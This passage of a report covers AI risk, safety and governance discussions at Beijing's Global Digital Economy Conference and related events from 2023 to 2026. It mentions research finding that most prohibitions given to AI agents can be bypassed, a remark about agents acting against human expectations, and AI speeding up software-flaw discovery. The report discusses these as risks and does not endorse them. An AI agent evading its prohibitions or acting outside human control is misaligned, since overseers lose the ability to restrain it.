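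The four product trials are part of the 2023 partnership plan. In each, a Beijing supplier agreed to provide AI products, and an organisation in Xiongan, the new city that the central government is building in neighbouring Hebei province, agreed to try them. A trial is a smaller commitment than a purchase but more specific than the plan's early targets for numbers of applications. The press accounts do not identify the eight participants or their products.

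Four more pairs of partners agreed to joint projects, which the accounts do describe. One will test AI in Chaoyang's water services, another will manage a park, a third will develop agents for health care, and the fourth will put robots in the district's government service hall to guide visitors. The robots' job is more modest and easier to check than that of the large model the city had announced three years earlier to answer the public's questions about government services.

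Chaoyang also used the forum to promote its own AI industry. It presented the first results of an "AI block" called Guangzhi Space (光智空间), which will focus on optics, quantum technology and displays. It also opened a national contest for AI-generated content. The forum offered entrepreneurs born since 2000 help finding technology, staff, customers and finance.

### What changed after 2023

At the 2023 summit, Zhipu promoted a series of chatbots and the city released datasets that included newspaper articles and laws. By 2026 the main topics were agents that carry out work and models that might control robots. At a session outside the AI forum on 2 July, CAICT started a test network for an "internet of agents" and named the first "agent factories", according to Xinhua's *2026全球数字经济大会观察* (2026). Xinhua also reported that one industrial software platform in Beijing had produced more than 1,200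 agents, but did not report how many were in regular use by companies.

Agents need far more computing power than chatbots because they work in a loop that repeats many times. Wang Yu, a professor at Tsinghua University and founder of a computing company, told Xinhua that a task an agent plans for itself takes over a hundred times as much computing power as a single chat. Officials have started to present token production as an industry in its own right. Beijing's first "token factory" can produce more than 1.4 trillion tokens a day and has a long-term goal of 10 trillion, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing banks on high-tech for global digital edge* (2026). These figures measure capacity rather than useful work, since agents also use tokens when they repeat mistakes.

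Of the 13 speakers at the 2023 summit, Zhou Hongyi, Fang Han and Zhu Jun appear again in Zhang Xiaoxia's account of 2026. BAAI, which had no speaker in 2023, sent its director. Moonshot AI, JD Cloud, Kingsoft Cloud and the chip designer Moore Threads were also new. Moore Threads spoke about computing power, as Huawei had in 2023. Nobody from Zhipu, Huawei, Alibaba or Megvii appears in the account, though all four had speakers in 2023.

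Those absent from the forum may have taken part in some of the conference's dozens of other sessions. More than 100 Beijing companies, including Baidu and the model developer 01.AI, also exhibited that month at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's Hardcore Innovation Power Shines on Global AI Stage* (2026). Fang Han and Zhu Zheng spoke in both cities.

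## What speakers said about AI risk, safety and ethics

Speakers at the conference have discussed the dangers of AI mostly outside the main AI forum, in forums on digital security, finance and data and in a series of closed-door discussions in 2026. The dangers they named were unreliable output, data leaks, cyberattacks, gaps in the law and unequal access. The only record of their remarks is usually a sentence or two in a newspaper. Neither China Science Daily nor Zhang Xiaoxia mentions a talk on safety in their accounts of the main AI forum of July 2026.

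### Unreliable output and data leaks

At the AI Summit on 2 July 2023, Zhou Hongyi of 360 called large models "unreliable" and advised companies and government bodies to "keep LLMs in a cage" (Shen, 2023, *Chinese tech entrepreneur says large language models should be ‘kept in a cage’*). He meant that they should run a model separately from their existing business and treat it as a "co-pilot". He said a model built directly into a company's operations and used for complicated applications could be hard to restrain.

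The advice fits the danger because an employee has a chance to catch a model's wrong answer if the model cannot change a customer's account itself. This only works if the employee checks, and people tend to check less as errors become rarer. The advice is also in some tension with Zhou's case for selling models to companies, in which a public model's lack of connection to internal operations was an obstacle to overcome.

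Agents sharpen that conflict because they need access to a company's systems to do much work. At the Inclusion conference in Shanghai in September 2026, Wei Tao, chief technology security officer of the payments company Ant Group, cited research in which about 80% of the prohibitions given to agents could be bypassed. Wei proposed controlling unpredictable AI with "deterministic structures", according to Southern Metropolis Daily's *如何管行为、管关系？* (2026). One example would be an ordinary program that blocks any payment above a fixed limit, whatever the agent decides. This is a looser version of Zhou's cage that is more practical for agents.

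Zhu Jun of Tsinghua University also spoke at the 2023 summit about the security risks of large models and how Zhu's team works to manage them. Kate Yuan reports the topic but not what Zhu said about it. Zhu may have meant leaks, tricks that make a model ignore its rules, or something more serious. The panel that day included Tian Tian, chief executive of the AI security company RealAI, but its stated subjects were investment, algorithms and models.

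Two years later, Chen Wenhui, a former vice-chairman of China's banking and insurance regulator, told the conference's Digital Finance Forum that financial institutions should embrace large models but be mindful of the risks. *Beijing's Landmark Digital Economy Project Lands 16 Firms in Deals* (Zhu Yanran, 2025) reports no specific danger or remedy. A bank could do little with such a general warning, because the right response depends on the risk. It would need to check the output of a model that invents figures in a loan application, but isolate a model that might leak customers' records. Li Dongrong, a former deputy governor of the central bank, was a little more specific and asked for better governance of data security.

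At a 2026 forum on the value of data, Jin Jian of CAICT said the real difficulty is whether owners can still control data, trace it and tell whose it is after it leaves their hands. Guo Tingting, who reported the talk, does not describe a remedy. Training a model on the data makes the problem harder, because a company that deletes a file still cannot easily remove what the model has learned from it.

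### The digital security forums

Li Junhua, head of the United Nations Department of Economic and Social Affairs, addressed the Digital Security Forum in July 2023. The full text is in the United Nations' *Keynote Speech 2023 Global Digital Economy Conference* (2023). Li warned of misinformation, disinformation, hate speech, cybercrime and the militarisation of cyberspace, and attributed them to the misuse of digital tools in general. Li named AI as one of several technologies with "huge potential" for human well-being and said the UN was working on AI ethics.

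Li's remedies were regulation and the Global Digital Compact, a set of principles that UN members were then negotiating and adopted in 2024. Regulation can restrain platforms that spread hate speech, but it is less clear how non-binding principles would limit the militarisation of cyberspace, since the governments that agree to them also run the cyber forces.

In 2025 the conference's main digital security forum was also the opening of the Beijing Cyber Security Conference. It was held on 5 June, a month before the rest of the programme, according to the organisers' press release, *2025 Beijing Cyber Security Conference Opens* (GDEC 2025, 2025). Sun Weimin, chief engineer of the Cyberspace Administration of China, pointed to the more than 400 registered models and to new rules on fakes. Huanqiu reported that anyone who publishes AI-generated content on a platform must now label it, which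 helps readers when the publisher is honest, though fraudsters have good reason to leave the labels off.

Zhao Zhiguo, a former chief engineer of the industry ministry, said that AI amplifies threats, speeds up attacks and widens the gap between attackers and defenders. Ouyang (2025) reports in *AI calls for more robust cybersecurity* that participants wanted closer cooperation between government and companies and more integrated defences.

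The security industry has responded to AI's risks with more AI. The Beijing Cyber Security Conference of June 2024, whose link to that year's Global Digital Economy Conference is unclear, had "AI drives security" as its theme. Its speakers worried about the security of training data and about false content, according to *2024 北京网络安全大会专刊* (2024), a special issue from the security company Qi-Anxin (奇安信). They thought AI should solve the problems that AI had created, which Jiang Nan of the oil company Sinopec called using magic to defeat magic. At the 2025 conference's big data forum, 360 similarly promoted its own AI platform for security staff, according to 360 Tech Engineering's *How AI is Revolutionizing Security Operations* (2025). AI can certainly help to spot attacks, but it helps less with bad training data, which people have to keep out before the model is trained.

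### The closed-door discussions of 2026

Dozens of Chinese and foreign experts took part in closed-door discussions during the conference of 2–5 July 2026. The main account, Economic Information Daily's *智能体入场 数字经济迎来一场“主体革命”* (2026), reports a consensus that autonomous agents are becoming participants in the economy alongside people. The experts thought that systems of payment, computing power, security and property, all designed for people, were not ready for agents. The newspaper chose the quotations, so it is hard to tell how many participants shared this view or what the others objected to.

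Tang Jie made the most confident forecast, saying that large models were moving from perception to cognition and that fully autonomous systems of agents would reshape production. The newspaper introduces Tang only as a professor at Tsinghua University, but Tang is also a founder and the chief scientist of Zhipu, which sells models for agents. The newspaper does not report whether Tang discussed how people would supervise or stop such systems.

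### Faster attacks and the 15% rule

In the closed-door discussions, Wu Jianping, director of the Zhongguancun Laboratory and a professor at Tsinghua, warned that large models let less skilled people find advanced software flaws, and much sooner. Wu said attackers can also build shorter and better-hidden attack chains, the sequences of steps that lead from a first flaw to control of a system. Wu was particularly concerned about critical infrastructure.

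360 founder Zhou Hongyi, who again had a product to sell, made a stronger claim at about the same time at the Internet Security Conference, which he chairs. He said that Anthropic's Mythos model had made finding flaws about a hundred times faster, at less than a thousandth of the cost. Economic Daily's *筑牢智能体发展安全防线* (2026) quotes the figures without a source.

Ren Kui of Hangzhou Dianzi University told the Inclusion conference that AI can complete an attack as little as 27 seconds after finding a flaw, while serious flaws take a long time to fix.

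As a remedy, Wu proposed that China take an active part in international standards bodies and build a broad consensus on cybersecurity. Common standards could eventually make software safer and help countries share warnings, but they take years to write and would do little in the meantime to speed up repairs.

Qi Xiangdong, Qi-Anxin's chairman, proposed that government bodies, companies and operators of critical infrastructure spend at least 15% of their IT budgets on cybersecurity and put security contracts out to tender separately from other IT work. He also wanted the authorities to build test centres for AI security products and to issue vouchers, presumably to help companies pay for the tests.

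Qi-Anxin would obviously benefit from the proposal. A month earlier, at the 2026 Beijing Cyber Security Conference, Qi had said that the cybersecurity market grows with digitalisation (Li Linxu, 2026, *AI Era Unleashes New Cybersecurity Imperatives*). The proposal could still be right. Managers often cut security first because its benefits are invisible until something goes wrong, and a minimum would protect it.

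However, a percentage is a crude measure of how much security an organisation needs. An office that buys expensive computers would have to spend more on security than one that runs a water system on old equipment, although an attack on the water system could do far more harm. The rule would also count a new monitoring product and a month of repair work equally. Separate tenders protect the security budget, but they can encourage an organisation to add security after designing a system. The 2025 security forum, whose theme was "built-in security", had called for the opposite. Economic Information Daily gives no reason for choosing 15% over 10% or 20%.

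### Agents, payments and the law

Zhang Xiaojing, who directs a finance institute at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, spoke about payments, citing a McKinsey forecast that AI agents could drive $3 trillion to $5 trillion of commerce worldwide by 2030. Payment systems generally assume that a person or company holds the account, has passed an identity check and has approved the transfer. An agent buying data or computing time might make thousands of tiny payments a day, too many for a person to sensibly approve each one.

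Zhang proposed recognising the limits of China's official digital currency and leaving room in the rules for agents to settle payments automatically. Zhang suggested that, under careful supervision, the state currency could be used alongside a "compliant" crypto system. This was a fairly bold suggestion in China, where regulators declared cryptocurrency trading services illegal in 2021.

The proposal to let agents pay does not settle who bears the loss when an agent buys the wrong thing. Chen Liang, who heads the AI law school at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, argued at the Inclusion conference that an agent cannot be legally responsible because it can make decisions but cannot understand their consequences or control its own conduct. Chen said responsibility should fall on whoever controlled the agent's goals, risk limits, training and the review of its output, could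 have prevented the harm, or profited from the action.

These tests will often point to different parties. A developer trains the model, a shop sets the agent's spending limit, and a customer benefits from the purchase. If the agent overspends because a third company's agent misled it, each of them can plausibly blame someone else. Under Chen's principle the machine can't be blamed, but a court would still have to divide the loss among the parties.

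At the 2023 summit, Li Aijun of the China University of Political Science and Law analysed the use of training data from a legal perspective. Kate Yuan does not report Li's conclusions. The Interim Measures, dated eight days later, required providers to use lawful sources and respect intellectual property, but did not settle whether training on a published work requires payment.

Francis Gurry, a former head of the World Intellectual Property Organization, took up that question in the 2026 discussions, asking whether there should be payment for the inspiration that machine creation takes from human creation. Gurry called this a fundamental question, but the newspaper reports no answer. Gurry now chairs the Global Digital Economy Cities Alliance, which Beijing and more than 40 other cities founded at the 2025 conference and which includes AI ethics among its topics.

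Whether people think AI developers should pay for the works they train on depends largely on whether they see training as inspiration, like looking at paintings, or as the use of raw material. Painters do not pay every artist who has influenced them, and copyright generally protects particular works rather than styles. But a developer copies millions of works to train a model, and the result may compete with the people who made them.

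Chen Yulu, president of Nankai University and a senior member of the national legislature's finance committee, said a market alone may handle data badly because many companies can use the same data without using it up, and its use affects people outside the sale. Chen wanted the market to lead, the government to set rules and society to take part. Nearly everyone could accept this division of roles, partly because it leaves open what the rules should be.

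### Unequal access and energy

Yang Yong, a member of the conference's international advisory committee, wanted cities to use guidelines for "digital-friendly" cities to improve digital inclusion. They could start with services that suit older people, trustworthy digital identities and safe data transfers across borders. Services for older people address digital exclusion most directly, because a city can check whether a 75-year-old can book a doctor's appointment and fix the service if not.

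The cities report that Gurry presented at the 2026 opening ceremony makes a similar argument. According to Zhang Han, it assesses a city's digitalisation partly by whether vulnerable groups can take part. It covers 24 cities but does not rank them by a single score, which makes it easier for them to cooperate but puts less pressure on those that do badly on inclusion to improve. In the closed-door discussions, Wang Xingxing, founder of the robot maker Unitree, spoke about access to computing and asked for robotics clusters that smaller companies could share.

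Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, argued that AI for good must also be green. Gong proposed a "green token" standard that would attach information about renewable electricity and carbon emissions to tokens. Beijing could begin with a local standard and try to make it national or international.

Such a standard could help customers choose a cleaner supplier, but it would not limit total emissions. At Wang Yu's ratio of a hundred to one between an agent's task and a chat, halving the emissions per unit of computing would still leave the task emitting fifty times as much as a chat did before the cut. Large and small models also use very different amounts of energy per token, so a fair comparison would have to account for the work done.

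Gong's proposal, like several others, also had a competitive side. Xu Xiaolan, head of the Chinese Institute of Electronics, wanted China to build its own system for testing world models before global standards were fixed. The investor Kai-Fu Lee expected competition over applications to turn into competition over rules. A standard can make a product safer and also favour the companies that helped write it. Xinhua's *As AI races ahead, China bets on a people-centered digital future* (2026) reports that experts at the conference made a more cooperative request, for regular multilateral talks on problems such as data security.

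### Loss of control, deception and catastrophic misuse

The published accounts of the conference do not mention AI systems escaping human control, models deceiving their developers, or the use of AI to make biological or chemical weapons. Zhou came closest to discussing loss of control in 2023, when he said a model could be "hard to restrain", but he was talking about business software. The closest remark to a warning about catastrophic misuse was Wu's warning about critical infrastructure.

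This is weak evidence of what speakers said. The longest discussions were held in private, and the content of Zhu Jun's talk on security risks is missing. Several people who spoke at the conference have discussed such dangers elsewhere. Zhao Zhiguo told the Internet Security Conference in 2026 that agents might act against human expectations, with unpredictable results, and called this "decisions out of control". Zhou Bowen, who spoke at the 2023 summit as a start-up founder, argued in Shanghai a year later for advancing AI's capabilities and safety together. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) describes that speech and an exchange at BAAI's conference in June 2024, where the head of Baichuan, another model developer, compared advanced AI to nuclear bombs in its potential to cause human extinction. Moonshot AI's chief executive spoke there of a model having its own intentions, and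 Zhipu's said the company had signed international safety commitments.

Other conferences have given these subjects more prominence. According to China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference* (2023), BAAI's conference in June 2023, three weeks before the AI Summit, focused particularly on AI risk and ethics, and its speakers included the safety advocates Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The 2024 declaration of Shanghai's World AI Conference called for preventing the use of AI for hacking or by terrorists. At the 2026 conference, the national planning commission and other departments released an action plan that had cooperation on safety governance as one of its eight parts, and governments signed an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to the weekly digest *网信产业动态周报* (2026). The Global Digital Economy Conference's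 main documents are city plans, company agreements and reports on the digital economy.

Shanghai also held a forum on frontier AI and agent safety on 19 July 2026, two weeks after the Beijing conference closed. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio warned that safeguards might not keep up with AI's abilities. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, presented a system that monitors more than 80 models from 16 companies for five risks: cyberattacks, biological misuse, chemical misuse, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Wei Kai of CAICT, who had presented standards for large models at Beijing's 2023 summit, spoke about the value of testing, according to Economic Information Daily's *AI迈入智能体时代 安全能力建设提速* (2026).

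Concordia AI counted 15 forums on safety or governance among the 107 at Shanghai's 2024 conference, up from 10 of 133 a year earlier. None of the seven AI forums at Beijing's 2024 Zhongguancun Forum was on either subject, but speakers at two of them raised safety. One proposed test data for large models, and the other discussed the risks of several agents working together.
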